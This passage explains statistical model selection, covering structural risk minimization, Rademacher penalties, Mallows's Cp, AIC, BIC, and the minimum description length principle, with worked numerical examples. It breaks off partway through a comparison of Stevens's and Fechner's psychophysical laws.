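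Universal consistency is weaker still. It requires the risk to approach the lowest achievable value for every distribution, but the speed may depend on the distribution, and the method need not identify the true class. Latorre cites a theorem that the risk of SRM approaches the lowest risk of any classifier, with probability one, if the classes together approximate that risk for every distribution and Σ e^(−d_k) is finite. The finite sum allows class weights proportional to e^(−d_k). The penalty term d_k log(en) already allows for these weights, because it equals d_k log n + d_k.

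*Understanding Machine Learning* describes a rule called Memorize, which stores the training examples, predicts the majority label for any x it has seen, and predicts a fixed default label otherwise. On a countable domain the rule is universally consistent, because every x with positive probability eventually appears in the sample, yet it never generalises to a new x. Consistency is therefore a poor reason to trust a method at a realistic sample size.

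### Penalties measured on the sample

The VC penalty has to be large enough for the worst distribution. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, combines known upper and lower bounds to show that SRM with VC penalties has the best possible worst-case risk, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. But most problems are easier than the worst case, so the penalty is larger than it needs to be and SRM selects classes that are too small. For some neural networks the analyst doesn't know the VC dimension d and has to use an upper bound, which makes the penalty even larger.

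Lugosi and Nobel give a simple case in which x takes only twenty different values. However rich the class is, its members can label those values in at most 2^20 ways, regardless of n. A VC penalty doesn't reflect this limit if the analyst computed the VC dimension d for the whole plane.

One remedy is to count the labelings, S_k, that the class produces on the actual sample points. Bartlett and colleagues show that √((12 log S_k + log 4)/n) can replace the VC penalty, apart from a small term in log k. If 10,000 examples take only twenty distinct input values, S_k is at most 2^20 and this penalty is at most about 0.13, even for a class of infinite VC dimension. However, S_k is usually hard to compute.

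Their general theorem is more flexible. Suppose that for each class k we have an estimate of the risk of ĥ_k that is rarely much too low: the probability that the risk exceeds the estimate by more than ε is at most c·exp(−2mε²) for some constants c and m. Then the estimate minus the training error, plus √(log k/m), is a valid penalty, and the selected hypothesis satisfies an oracle inequality. The term √(log k/m) serves the same purpose as the class weights, since it reduces the failure probability for class k by a factor of k². The error rate on m held-out examples satisfies the condition with c = 1. The other estimates in the paper use the whole sample for fitting.

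One estimate of the penalty is the maximal discrepancy. To compute it, we split the sample into two halves and find the rule in H_k whose error rate on the first half exceeds its error rate on the second by the most. The difference between these two error rates is the estimate. A rich class contains rules that do badly on one half and well on the other by chance, so its discrepancy is large.

One extra run of ERM finds that rule, using a copy of the sample with every label in the first half flipped. If the lowest training error on this altered sample is e, the discrepancy is 1 − 2e. A class with e = 0.45 therefore has a discrepancy of 0.10, and a class with e = 0.30 has a discrepancy of 0.40. A class that shatters the sample reaches e = 0 and has the maximum discrepancy of 1. As before, the penalty includes a term in log k as well as the discrepancy.

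### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity uses random splits in place of a fixed one. For each example i, toss a fair coin to get a sign r_i of +1 or −1, and define

Rad_n(H) = max over h in H of |(1/n) Σ r_i · 1{h(x_i) ≠ y_i}|,

where 1{h(x_i) ≠ y_i} is 1 if h gets example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The Rademacher complexity of H is the average of Rad_n(H) over the coin tosses. (Many authors put the values h(x_i) in the sum in place of the errors.) Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, prove general risk bounds in terms of this kind of quantity and apply them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines.

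The signs divide the sample into two random groups, and the sum compares the number of mistakes in each. A rule fixed in advance makes similar numbers of mistakes in both groups, so its sum is of order 1/√n. A class that shatters the sample contains a rule that is wrong on exactly the examples with r_i = +1, which makes the sum about 1/2. Computing Rad_n(H) amounts to running ERM on randomly relabeled data, as Koltchinskii shows, and a class that fits the random labels well is too large for the sample.

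The link to risk uses the imaginary second sample from the proof of the VC bound. Replace the risk of each hypothesis with its error rate on the second sample. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples doesn't change the distribution of the difference in error rates, so we can attach a random sign to each term. The signed sum then separates into one part for each sample, and each part contributes at most the expected value of Rad_n(H). This gives

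E[max |R_n(h) − R(h)|] ≤ 2 E[Rad_n(H)].

The reverse bound also holds: E[Rad_n(H)] is at most 2 E[max |R_n(h) − R(h)|] + 1/√n. So on any distribution, Rademacher complexity overstates the largest gap by at most a constant factor and a term of order 1/√n. VC dimension lacks this property, which is the main argument for measuring capacity on the sample.

Koltchinskii turns this into a selection rule that minimises

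R_n(ĥ_k) + 2 Rad_n(H_k) + 3t_k/√n,

where the analyst fixes the numbers t_k in advance. The risk of the selected hypothesis exceeds the minimised sum with probability at most Σ exp(−2t_k²/3), so exp(−2t_k²/3) corresponds to w(k)δ. A single set of coin tosses is enough, because changing one example or one sign has only a small effect on Rad_n.

The constants are still not small. For the first class in the worked example, w(1)δ = 0.025 requires t_1 to be about 2.35. The last term is then 0.07 at n = 10,000, not counting any contribution from the capacity of the class.

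Bartlett and colleagues use a quantity closely related to the maximal discrepancy. They set each r_i by a coin toss, find the maximum over h of (2/n) Σ r_i · 1{h(x_i) ≠ y_i}, and average this maximum over many sets of tosses. Averaging makes the estimate more stable. The term for the choice of class is 3√(log k/n), compared with about 4.6√(log k/n) for the maximal discrepancy, but each set of tosses requires another run of ERM.

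All these penalties depend on how well the analyst can solve the ERM problem. Finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is often computationally hard, and an algorithm that misses the best fit to the flipped labels will understate the capacity of the class. Bartlett and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If the algorithm in fact searches a smaller class inside H_k, and the analyst uses the same algorithm for both the original and the flipped labels, the theorem applies to that smaller class. Koltchinskii is more worried, because the accuracy of an approximate solution is often unknown.

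Lugosi and Nobel use half the data to build a finite "cover" of each class, a set of rules such that every rule in the class behaves much like one of them on that half. They include the logarithm of the cover's size in the penalty and use the other half of the data to select the rule. The method can be consistent even when every class has infinite VC dimension, but they concede that it isn't generally feasible to compute.

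### Hierarchies that depend on the data

The penalties so far depend on the sample, but the classes are fixed before the data are seen. An analyst who builds a class around the best-fitting curve after seeing the data loses the guarantee, as in the degree-nine polynomial example. Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, found that a guarantee still holds if the classes depend on the data in a restricted way.

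Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a formula that scores how favourable a sample is to a given hypothesis, called the hypothesis's "luckiness". The scores on the observed sample then rank the hypotheses, and luckier ones get smaller penalties. For the guarantee to hold, a high score on the sample has to imply, with high probability, that the hypotheses scoring at least that high produce few labelings of the sample combined with a second one. The VC argument then works much as before. A formula that only rewards a good fit doesn't meet this condition for a rich class, because many curves can fit the first sample perfectly and still label the second differently.

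The standard example of such a score is the margin of a linear separator, the distance γ from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. If all the points lie within a distance R of the origin, the capacity term in the bound depends on R²/γ² and not on the number of coordinates. Bartlett and colleagues use a bound of this kind, in which the risk is at most

K/n + 27.18 √((1/n)[(R²/γ²)(log² n + 84) + log(4/δ)]),

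where K is the number of examples that the separator doesn't classify correctly with a margin of at least γ. The dimension has disappeared, so the bound applies even with more parameters than examples. But the margin can't exceed R, and even with γ = R and δ = 0.05 the second term stays above 1 until n reaches about 170,000. The bound explains how a separator with very many parameters could generalise, but it is too loose to serve as a numerical penalty on most data sets.

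Later work moved further from fixed classes. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* gives an SRM procedure over data-dependent hierarchies and proves that it is consistent. Because the ERM problem on relabeled data is difficult to solve, Koltchinskii proposes building up a finite pool of functions during fitting and computing the Rademacher penalty on that pool alone. Boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into a complex one, also proceeds step by step, and it often predicts well despite the complexity of the result. Koltchinskii suggests that the relevant complexity for such methods may be that of the functions the algorithm actually visits. *Algorithmic Luckiness* replaces the whole class with the functions that a given learning algorithm could have produced, which gives a measure of effective capacity that can differ between two algorithms searching the same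 class.

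## When is the number of parameters the right penalty?

SRM penalties are large because they have to hold for every distribution. In the 1970s several statisticians instead studied how much better, on average, a fitted model does on its own sample than on new data. In linear regression this average gap is exactly proportional to the parameter count p. For other models, using p as the penalty relies on a large-sample approximation, and neural networks violate most of its conditions.

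### Linear regression and Mallows's Cp

Suppose the inputs x_1, …, x_n are fixed and the outcomes are y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, where the ε_i are independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². We fit p coefficients by least squares to get fitted values ŷ_i, then draw a second set of outcomes y'_i at the same inputs with fresh noise. *Mallow's Cp derivation*, from the University of Michigan course DATASCI 415, calculates how much worse the fitted values predict the second set than the first.

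When we expand the two squared errors, Σ y_i² and Σ y'_i² have the same expectation, and Σ ŷ_i² appears in both. Only the cross terms differ, so the expected gap is

(2/n) E[Σ (y_i − y'_i) ŷ_i] = (2/n) Σ Cov(ε_i, ŷ_i).

The gap therefore depends on how closely each fitted value follows its own noise. Least squares projects the list of outcomes onto a p-dimensional space, so ŷ = Py for some projection matrix P. If ε_i rises by 1, ŷ_i rises by the diagonal entry P_ii, which makes the covariance σ²P_ii. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, here p, and the gap is

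2σ²p/n.

The simplest case is p = 1, where we predict every outcome with the sample mean. The expected training error is σ²(1 − 1/n) and the expected error on fresh outcomes is σ²(1 + 1/n), a gap of 2σ²/n. Half of the gap arises because the sample mean fits the sample better than the true mean does, and half because it predicts fresh outcomes worse. The formula for the gap holds at every sample size, whether or not f is in the class.

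Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, put the correction into the statistic

C_p = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p,

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance, usually from the largest class. C_p estimates the total squared distance between the fitted values and the true f(x_i), in units of σ². If the class contains f, C_p should be close to p.

Mallows meant analysts to plot C_p against p and look at the pattern, and he advised against simply taking the lowest point. In a data set with ten predictors, 39 of the 58 subsets he checked passed a test of adequacy, so no single subset was clearly best. He also calculated the effect of taking the lowest point when the predictors are uncorrelated and n is large. This rule keeps a predictor when its estimated coefficient is more than √2 standard errors from zero, so it keeps a useless predictor with probability 15.73%.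 In the worst case, where every true coefficient is 1.88 standard errors from zero, the expected error is 65% higher than with every predictor kept. A stricter rule that tests each coefficient at the 5% level can have an expected error 146% higher than with every predictor kept.

### AIC

In 1973, Akaike extended the correction from squared error to any likelihood. Let q_θ be a probability density with a vector θ of p parameters, let L(θ) = Σ ln q_θ(y_i) be the log-likelihood, and let θ̂ maximise it. Akaike judged a fitted density by M(θ̂), where M(θ) = E[ln q_θ(Y)] is the expected log-density of a new observation Y. Maximising M is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

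Let θ* maximise M. The amount by which L(θ̂) overstates nM(θ̂) has three parts, in a decomposition that *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) takes from Takeuchi:

- L(θ̂) − L(θ*), the gain on the sample from fitting θ.
- L(θ*) − nM(θ*), which is zero on average because θ* does not depend on the sample.
- nM(θ*) − nM(θ̂), the loss on new data from using θ̂ in place of θ*.

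Near their peaks, L and nM are roughly quadratic with the same curvature. The first and third parts are then each about (n/2)(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ*), where J is minus the matrix of second derivatives of M at θ*. In large samples, θ̂ − θ* has covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n, where I is the covariance matrix of the gradient of ln q_θ(Y) at θ*. The two parts together have the expected value

tr(J · J⁻¹IJ⁻¹) = tr(IJ⁻¹).

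If the class contains the true distribution, I and J are both equal to the Fisher information matrix. The product IJ⁻¹ is then the p × p identity matrix, and its trace is p. So AIC chooses the class that minimises

−L(θ̂) + p.

Most software reports twice this number, −2L(θ̂) + 2p. For linear regression with known noise variance, AIC and C_p always choose the same class.

De Leeuw (2011), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, calls Akaike's article "an ideas paper" because it gives expansions without precise conditions. Akaike and his students supplied the conditions later. Akaike worked with a nested sequence of subspaces and was most interested in classes that are slightly wrong, where approximation error and estimation error are about the same size. In one of his examples, Peter Whittle had used successive significance tests to choose an autoregression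 of order 4 for a time series, whereas minimizing AIC gave order 65. Akaike took this as a warning against successive tests, but an analyst who wanted to describe the process might have doubted AIC instead.

### When the class does not contain the truth

For a misspecified class, the trace can be far from p. Suppose we fit the mean and variance of a normal distribution to data from a Laplace distribution, so p = 2. The mean contributes 1 to the trace. The variance contributes (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis of the data, a measure of how heavy the tails are. This is 1 for normal data (κ = 3) but 2.5 for Laplace data (κ = 6), so the correct penalty is 3.5 rather than 2.

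Takeuchi proposed in 1976 to estimate tr(IJ⁻¹) from the data and use it in place of p. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) points out that this term reflects both the complexity of the class and its misspecification. However, according to *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014), the estimated trace has a large variance, whereas p has none. A badly misspecified class also tends to have a lower likelihood, so AIC can still choose well when the conditions of its derivation don't hold.

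Takeuchi's trace also turns up in cross-validation, as Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, each time without one observation, and adds up the log-densities of the omitted observations. Let s_i be the gradient of ln q_θ(y_i) at θ̂. Leaving out observation i moves the estimate by about −J⁻¹s_i/n, which changes the log-density of that observation by about −s_iᵀJ⁻¹s_i/n. Summed over all n observations, the changes come to about −tr(IJ⁻¹), so the cross-validation score is approximately

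L(θ̂) − tr(IJ⁻¹).

If the class contains the true distribution, the cross-validated log-likelihood is approximately L(θ̂) − p, where L(θ̂) is the maximised log-likelihood and p is the number of parameters. Maximising this is the same as minimising AIC. If the class doesn't contain the true distribution, cross-validation includes Takeuchi's correction without requiring a matrix estimate. Stone described his argument as heuristic. De Leeuw considers cross-validation "by far the most natural" justification for AIC, since both estimate how well a model fitted to one sample predicts another.

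### BIC

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, started from a different problem, which was to find the class with the highest posterior probability. If all classes are equally probable beforehand, this is the class with the highest marginal likelihood, the average likelihood of the data over the prior density g(θ):

∫ exp(L(θ)) g(θ) dθ.

For large n, nearly all of the integral comes from a small region around θ̂. The Laplace approximation treats L as quadratic there and g as constant, which leaves a Gaussian integral. Its logarithm is

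L(θ̂) − (p/2) ln n + [ln g(θ̂) + (p/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det J].

The terms in brackets stay bounded as n grows. BIC drops them and minimises

−L(θ̂) + (p/2) ln n,

or −2L(θ̂) + p ln n on the doubled scale. The factor ln n has a simple origin. The data narrow each parameter down to a range of width about 1/√n, so with p parameters only about n^(−p/2) of the prior probability lies on values that fit well. A class with more parameters spreads its prior probability over more values that the data rule out.

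Schwarz proved the result for independent observations from an exponential family (which includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions), with classes that are linear subspaces of the parameter space. His prior gives each class a positive probability, with a density that is bounded and locally bounded away from zero. BIC's penalty per parameter is larger than AIC's when ½ ln n exceeds 1, which means when there are eight or more observations. Schwarz added that, under his assumptions, Akaike's criterion can't be asymptotically optimal.

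BIC can differ from the log marginal likelihood by a constant even with unlimited data, so it is a rough guide when two classes have similar scores.

### A worked example

Suppose we fit polynomials of degree 1 to 4 to 100 observations with normal noise. Each class has one more parameter than it has coefficients, because we also estimate the noise variance. The BIC penalty is (ln 100)/2, or about 2.30, per parameter, and the AIC penalty is 1. Lower scores are better.

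| Degree | p | Maximised log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −150.0 | 153.0 | 156.9 |
| 2 | 4 | −146.0 | 150.0 | 155.2 |
| 3 | 5 | −144.5 | 149.5 | 156.0 |
| 4 | 6 | −144.3 | 150.3 | 158.1 |

AIC chooses degree 3 and BIC chooses degree 2. The quadratic term raises the log-likelihood by 4, which exceeds either criterion's penalty for an extra parameter. The cubic term adds 1.5, which exceeds AIC's penalty but not BIC's. The quartic term adds only 0.2, which is less than either penalty.

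Neither result is conclusive. If the true curve were a parabola, adding a cubic term would still raise the log-likelihood by 1.5 or more about 8% of the time. BIC favors degree 2 over degree 3 by 0.8, or posterior odds of about 2.2 to 1, and the terms that BIC drops could easily be larger than 0.8. An analyst with a different prior could prefer degree 3 on Bayesian grounds.

### What the derivations assume

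Both derivations treat the log-likelihood as a quadratic with a single peak, and they need n to be large enough for θ̂ to be close to it. Besides smoothness and independent observations, this requires four conditions:

- The parameter count p stays fixed while n grows.
- The parameters are identifiable, meaning that different values of θ give different distributions.
- The Fisher information matrix is positive definite, so the expected log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction and J⁻¹ exists.
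- The best θ lies in the interior of the parameter space, and the fitting procedure finds the maximum.

For AIC's penalty to be exactly p, the class must also contain the true distribution. *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* (2026) still makes this assumption, and suggests treating a model as correctly specified in practice if it passes a goodness-of-fit test.

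The corrected criterion AICc relaxes the first condition for linear regression with normal noise. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, give the extra term that Hurvich and Tsai derived in 1989, which on the scale used here is p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1). The whole penalty becomes

pn/(n − p − 1).

With n = 100 and p = 5, the AICc penalty is 5.3 instead of 5, and AICc still chooses degree 3 in the example. With p = 50 it would be 102, about twice the AIC penalty. If the log-likelihoods in the table came from only 20 observations, the cubic term would add 1.8 to the penalty instead of 1, and AICc would choose degree 2. The correction is needed because we estimate the noise variance from the same residuals. When the variance is known, the penalty p is exact for linear regression, as the derivation of C_p shows.

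A mixture of two normal distributions violates the other three conditions. Suppose a share w of the data comes from a normal distribution with mean μ, the rest comes from one with mean 0, and both have variance 1. If all the data actually comes from the distribution with mean 0, then w = 0 gives the true distribution for any μ, and μ = 0 gives it for any w. The best parameters therefore form two lines instead of a point, the line w = 0 lies on the boundary of the parameter space, and the log-likelihood is flat along both lines.

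Neural networks have the same problem. If a hidden unit's output weights are zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the network's output. Doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weights also leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling gives a flat direction for every hidden unit at every setting of the weights, so the Fisher information matrix is never positive definite. In large networks, p also tends not to be small compared with n, and training often stops before the likelihood reaches its maximum.

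Statisticians call such models singular. Drton and Plummer explain in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) that when the Fisher information matrix is singular, the log-likelihood has no quadratic approximation and the usual expansion behind BIC is generally false. Robert and Rousseau agree in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models* (2016) that dimension is typically a poor measure of these models' complexity. For many singular models, Sumio Watanabe's theory replaces p/2 with a learning coefficient λ, and *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) notes that the resulting penalty is smaller than BIC's.

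Some recent work applies Takeuchi's trace to neural networks anyway. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) reports that the trace tracks the gap between training and test performance well in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training. A quadratic approximation is most plausible in that regime, so the result is weak evidence about networks outside it. The trace is also hard to compute, because J has p² entries. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark of generalization measures, keeps only the diagonals of the matrices, which ignores every interaction between weights.

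### Consistency

Let H_k be the smallest class that contains the truth. A consistent criterion must reject every larger class with probability tending to one as the sample grows. If H_{k+1} adds one useless parameter, twice the gain in log-likelihood has approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. AIC keeps the parameter if the log-likelihood gain exceeds 1. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) gives the probability of this as about 16%, the same figure that Mallows found for C_p. More data don't reduce this probability, so AIC is not consistent.

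BIC keeps the useless parameter if it raises the log-likelihood by more than ½ ln n. The probability of this is about 3% at n = 100 and 0.24% at n = 10,000, and tends to zero as n grows. BIC also avoids underfitting for large n, because leaving out a parameter that matters lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of ln n.

A penalty smaller than BIC's would also be enough. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026), on choosing the number of factors in factor analysis, shows that the gain from useless parameters fluctuates by at most the order of ln ln n as the sample grows. BIC's penalty is large enough to offset these fluctuations, while a constant penalty per parameter is not. The Hannan–Quinn criterion uses a penalty of just over ln ln n per parameter, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the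 slowest growth that guarantees the right choice for all sufficiently large n. At n = 100 this penalty is about 1.5, between those of AIC and BIC.

These results depend on which classes are being compared. Among 20 useless, uncorrelated predictors, a search over all subsets by AIC keeps about three on average. But a step that adds ten useless parameters at once lowers AIC only about 3% of the time, because the average gain in log-likelihood is 5, the penalty is 10, and a sum of ten chance gains varies less relative to its mean than a single gain does. When the dimension of the data grows with n, AIC can become consistent. *Statistical inference for extremal directions in high-dimensional spaces* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this in a problem about extreme values, and *Estimation of the number of principal components in high-dimensional multivariate extremes* (2025)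 finds that the usual contrast between AIC and BIC is specific to fixed dimension.

### Efficiency

A criterion is efficient if the loss of the hypothesis it selects, divided by the lowest loss available from any class, tends to one. Loss here is the error beyond the unavoidable noise. Which criterion is efficient depends on whether any class in the sequence contains the truth.

If no class contains the true distribution, AIC is efficient under fairly general conditions. The best class gets larger as n grows, and its total loss over the n observations grows without limit. A chance gain of one or two units of log-likelihood is then too small to affect the comparison. BIC requires a gain of ½ ln n units for each added parameter, so it selects classes that are too small.

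If one of the nested classes contains the true model, BIC is efficient because it selects the right class. AIC is not efficient in this case because the probability that it selects too large a class doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows, and estimating parameters that should be zero adds error. Zhang and colleagues therefore reject the common advice to use AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation. BIC can predict better when a few strong effects stand out, and AIC can be better for a pilot study, where missing a real effect is worse than following up a false one.

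Whether AIC or BIC works better depends as much on the sample size as on whether a finite-dimensional class contains the truth. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) reports simulations in which AIC predicted much better even though such a class contained the truth, and others in which BIC was much more accurate even though no such class did. A finite-dimensional class with many small coefficients behaves like an infinite-dimensional one until there are enough data to estimate them. The paper proposes an index, computed from the data, for telling which situation the analyst is in.

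Consistency doesn't guarantee good prediction when all the classes are wrong, either. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of regression models in which the larger model predicts an independent copy of the data better, but the difference in log-likelihood stays bounded. As the sample grows, BIC and every other criterion whose penalty per parameter increases without limit therefore choose the smaller model with probability tending to one.

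### Yang's theorem

AIC also achieves the best possible worst-case rate of error in regression, a property called minimax-rate optimality. Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that no consistent criterion has this property, and that averaging over classes with Bayesian weights doesn't achieve it either.

A choice between two classes shows why requiring consistency is a problem. Let H_1 contain only constants and let H_2 add a slope. Suppose the rule keeps the slope when the square of its estimate divided by its standard error exceeds a threshold c_n, where n is the sample size. The threshold is 2 for AIC and ln n for BIC. A consistent rule needs c_n to grow without limit, because under a bounded threshold the probability of keeping a slope whose true value is zero does not shrink to zero as n grows.

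If the true slope is exactly √c_n standard errors from zero, the rule drops it about half the time. Each drop adds c_n to the error, in units of σ²/n, while always keeping the slope would add 1 on average. The rule's expected error is therefore at least c_n/2 times as large, and this ratio has no upper limit as c_n grows. For BIC with 10,000 observations, it is at least 4.6. Mallows's worst cases of 65% and 146% show the same effect for two fixed thresholds, where the increase in error is bounded.

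Yang's theorem covers every selection rule, including those that don't add a penalty of this form. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves that the conflict also arises when choosing the number of mixture components, so it isn't limited to regular models.

The slope that defeats BIC is not fixed, however. Measured in the original units it shrinks towards zero as n grows, and for any fixed slope BIC eventually makes the right choice. This leaves room for a criterion that is efficient for each fixed truth, whether or not the sequence contains it. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) pursues this for autoregressions. The version that Zhang and colleagues recommend minimises

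−2L(θ̂) + n^(2/3) (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p)

over classes no larger than the one AIC selects. The charge for the p-th parameter is proportional to 1/p, so it is heavy when a small class is competitive and light when only large classes fit well. In the polynomial example it chooses degree 2, as BIC does. Zhang and colleagues know of no other information criterion that is efficient in both situations and also consistent when the truth is in the sequence. By Yang's theorem it can't be minimax-rate optimal as well, so an analyst who needs protection against the worst case at a given sample size still has a reason to use AIC.

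## What does it mean to penalise description length?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, selects the class that gives the shortest complete description of the data, whereas AIC approximates expected prediction error and BIC approximates posterior probability. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible. A richer class can describe the data more briefly, but it takes more bits to specify which of its hypotheses the description uses.

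### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns each possible message a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 for the symbols a, b and c form a prefix code, so a receiver can split any string of them into codewords without separators. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 010 could mean a then b, or c then a.

Short codewords are scarce. If L(z) is the length of the codeword for z, Kraft's inequality states that every prefix code satisfies

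Σ 2^(−L(z)) ≤ 1.

To see why, toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down 0 or 1 each time. The string begins with the codeword for z with probability 2^(−L(z)). No string can begin with two codewords of a prefix code, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality are the codeword lengths of some prefix code. We can lay intervals of width 2^(−L(z)) side by side between 0 and 1, widest first, and take the first L(z) binary digits of each interval's left end as the codeword for z.

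Every prefix code therefore defines a probability distribution, 2^(−L(z)), although its total may be less than 1. Conversely, every distribution P defines a code with lengths −log₂ P(z), rounded up. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, builds the whole theory on this correspondence. Rounding adds less than one bit for the entire data set, so MDL ignores it. The negative base-2 log-likelihood is then a code length, and if the data come from P, no other code has a shorter expected length.

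No code compresses every sequence. If we fix a code in advance, the probability that it shortens a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

### Two-part codes

In Rissanen's first version of MDL, the sender transmits a hypothesis and then the data, using the code that the hypothesis defines. The method selects the hypothesis h that minimises

L(h) + L(data | h), where L(data | h) = −log₂ P(data | h).

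The selected class is the smallest one that contains h.

The first term raises a problem, because a real-valued parameter would take infinitely many bits to send exactly. Suppose the data are n coin tosses, θ is the probability of heads and θ̂ is the observed fraction of heads. Sender and receiver agree on a grid of values for θ with spacing s. The grid has about 1/s points, so specifying one takes log₂(1/s) bits. The nearest grid point is at most s/2 from θ̂, and using it in place of θ̂ lengthens the second part by at most about

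ns² / (8 θ̂(1 − θ̂) ln 2) bits.

The total description length is smallest when the grid spacing s is two standard errors of θ̂, which is 1/√n for θ̂ near ½. Stating the parameter then takes ½ log₂ n bits, and rounding it adds at most 0.72 bits to the description of the data. A finer grid uses extra bits for digits of θ̂ that the sample can't determine. For example, sending the exact number of heads takes log₂(n + 1) bits, about twice as many as sending the rounded parameter, and shortens the description of the data by less than one bit.

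Now take 1,000 tosses and two nested classes. H_1 contains only the fair coin, and H_2 contains every coin. The fair-coin code uses one bit per toss, or 1,000 bits, whatever the data are. If there are 600 heads, the fitted coin needs

−600 log₂ 0.6 − 400 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 971 bits

for the data and about 5 bits for θ, a total of 976, so MDL selects H_2. With 520 heads, the fitted coin needs 999 bits for the data and 5 for θ. The total of 1,004 is longer than the fair-coin code, so MDL selects H_1. The switch comes at 542 heads (or at 458, on the other side). A fair coin produces a result at least that uneven about 0.9% of the time.

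A class with p parameters costs about (p/2) log₂ n bits by the same reasoning, which is BIC's penalty in different units.

When there are many classes, the sender also has to encode the index k. Grünwald suggests a code that takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(2k²). These probabilities play the same role as the class weights in SRM, and Kraft's inequality is the requirement that the weights add up to at most 1.

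The weakness of the two-part method is that it doesn't specify a code for hypotheses. The same hypothesis can have a long codeword in one code and a short one in another. Grünwald reports that for many sequences of classes, the method is consistent with any code that stays fixed as the sample size n grows, but the amount of data it needs depends on the code.

### Normalised maximum likelihood

In 1996 Rissanen removed much of this freedom by giving each class a single code, with no separate codeword for the hypothesis. The aim is to keep regret small, where regret is the number of bits the code uses beyond what the best hypothesis in the class, chosen after seeing the data, would have needed.

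No code has zero regret on every data set. With two coin tosses, the coin that best fits each sequence gives probability 1 to two heads, 1 to two tails and ¼ to each mixed sequence. These numbers add up to 2.5, so they aren't a probability distribution. Dividing them by 2.5 gives the distribution 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A code based on this distribution has a regret of log₂ 2.5, about 1.32 bits, on all four sequences. Any other distribution gives at least one sequence a lower probability, and therefore a larger regret, so this code has the smallest worst-case regret.

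Shtarkov proved the general result in 1987. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution is

P_nml(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ_y P(y | θ̂(y)),

where the sum runs over every data set y of size n that could have occurred. The logarithm of the sum is the parametric complexity of the class, and MDL in this refined form selects the class that minimises

−log₂ P(x | θ̂(x)) + parametric complexity.

Parametric complexity measures how well the class can fit all possible data sets. It is zero for a class with one hypothesis, and close to log₂ M for a class of M distributions that are easy to tell apart from n observations. If each hypothesis predicts a single labeling with certainty, the complexity is the logarithm of the number of distinct labelings the class can produce, which is the count VC theory uses.

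For a smooth class with p parameters, the parametric complexity is approximately

(p/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ,

where I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix. With one parameter, the standard error of θ̂ is about 1/√(nI(θ)), and two hypotheses much closer than that are hard to distinguish. The range of θ therefore holds about √n ∫ √I(θ) dθ distinguishable hypotheses, and the formula is the logarithm of that number divided by √(2π). The integral doesn't change if we describe the same distributions with a different smooth parameter, such as the odds of heads.

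For coin tosses, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral is π, so the complexity is about ½ log₂ n + 0.33. At n = 1,000 the complexity is 5.3 bits, as if the class contained about 40 different coins. Grünwald's tutorial gives a much lower constant because it uses the reciprocal of the Fisher information.

The approximation needs much the same conditions as BIC, so it fails for mixtures and can be poor unless p is much smaller than n.

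A more basic problem is that the complexity is often infinite. If the data are normal with an unknown mean, the sum becomes an integral over all possible data, and it diverges because equal intervals of the sample mean contribute equally. Restricting the sample mean to lie between −K and K makes the complexity finite, but each doubling of K adds one bit. Rissanen's remedy was to send K first, using a code for integers. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, note that the problem affects nearly every parametric class for unbounded data. They favour multiplying the likelihood by a "luckiness function" of θ before normalising, which gives shorter codes to data that suit the favoured values. Both remedies still require the analyst to express some preference among hypotheses.

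### Equal parameter counts, unequal complexity

The Fisher-information integral allows two classes with the same p to have different penalties. Psychologists have two classic laws for how the perceived strength y of a stimulus, such as brightness, depends on its physical intensity x:

- Stevens's law: y = ax^b + noise.
- Fechner's law: y = a ln(x + b) + noise.

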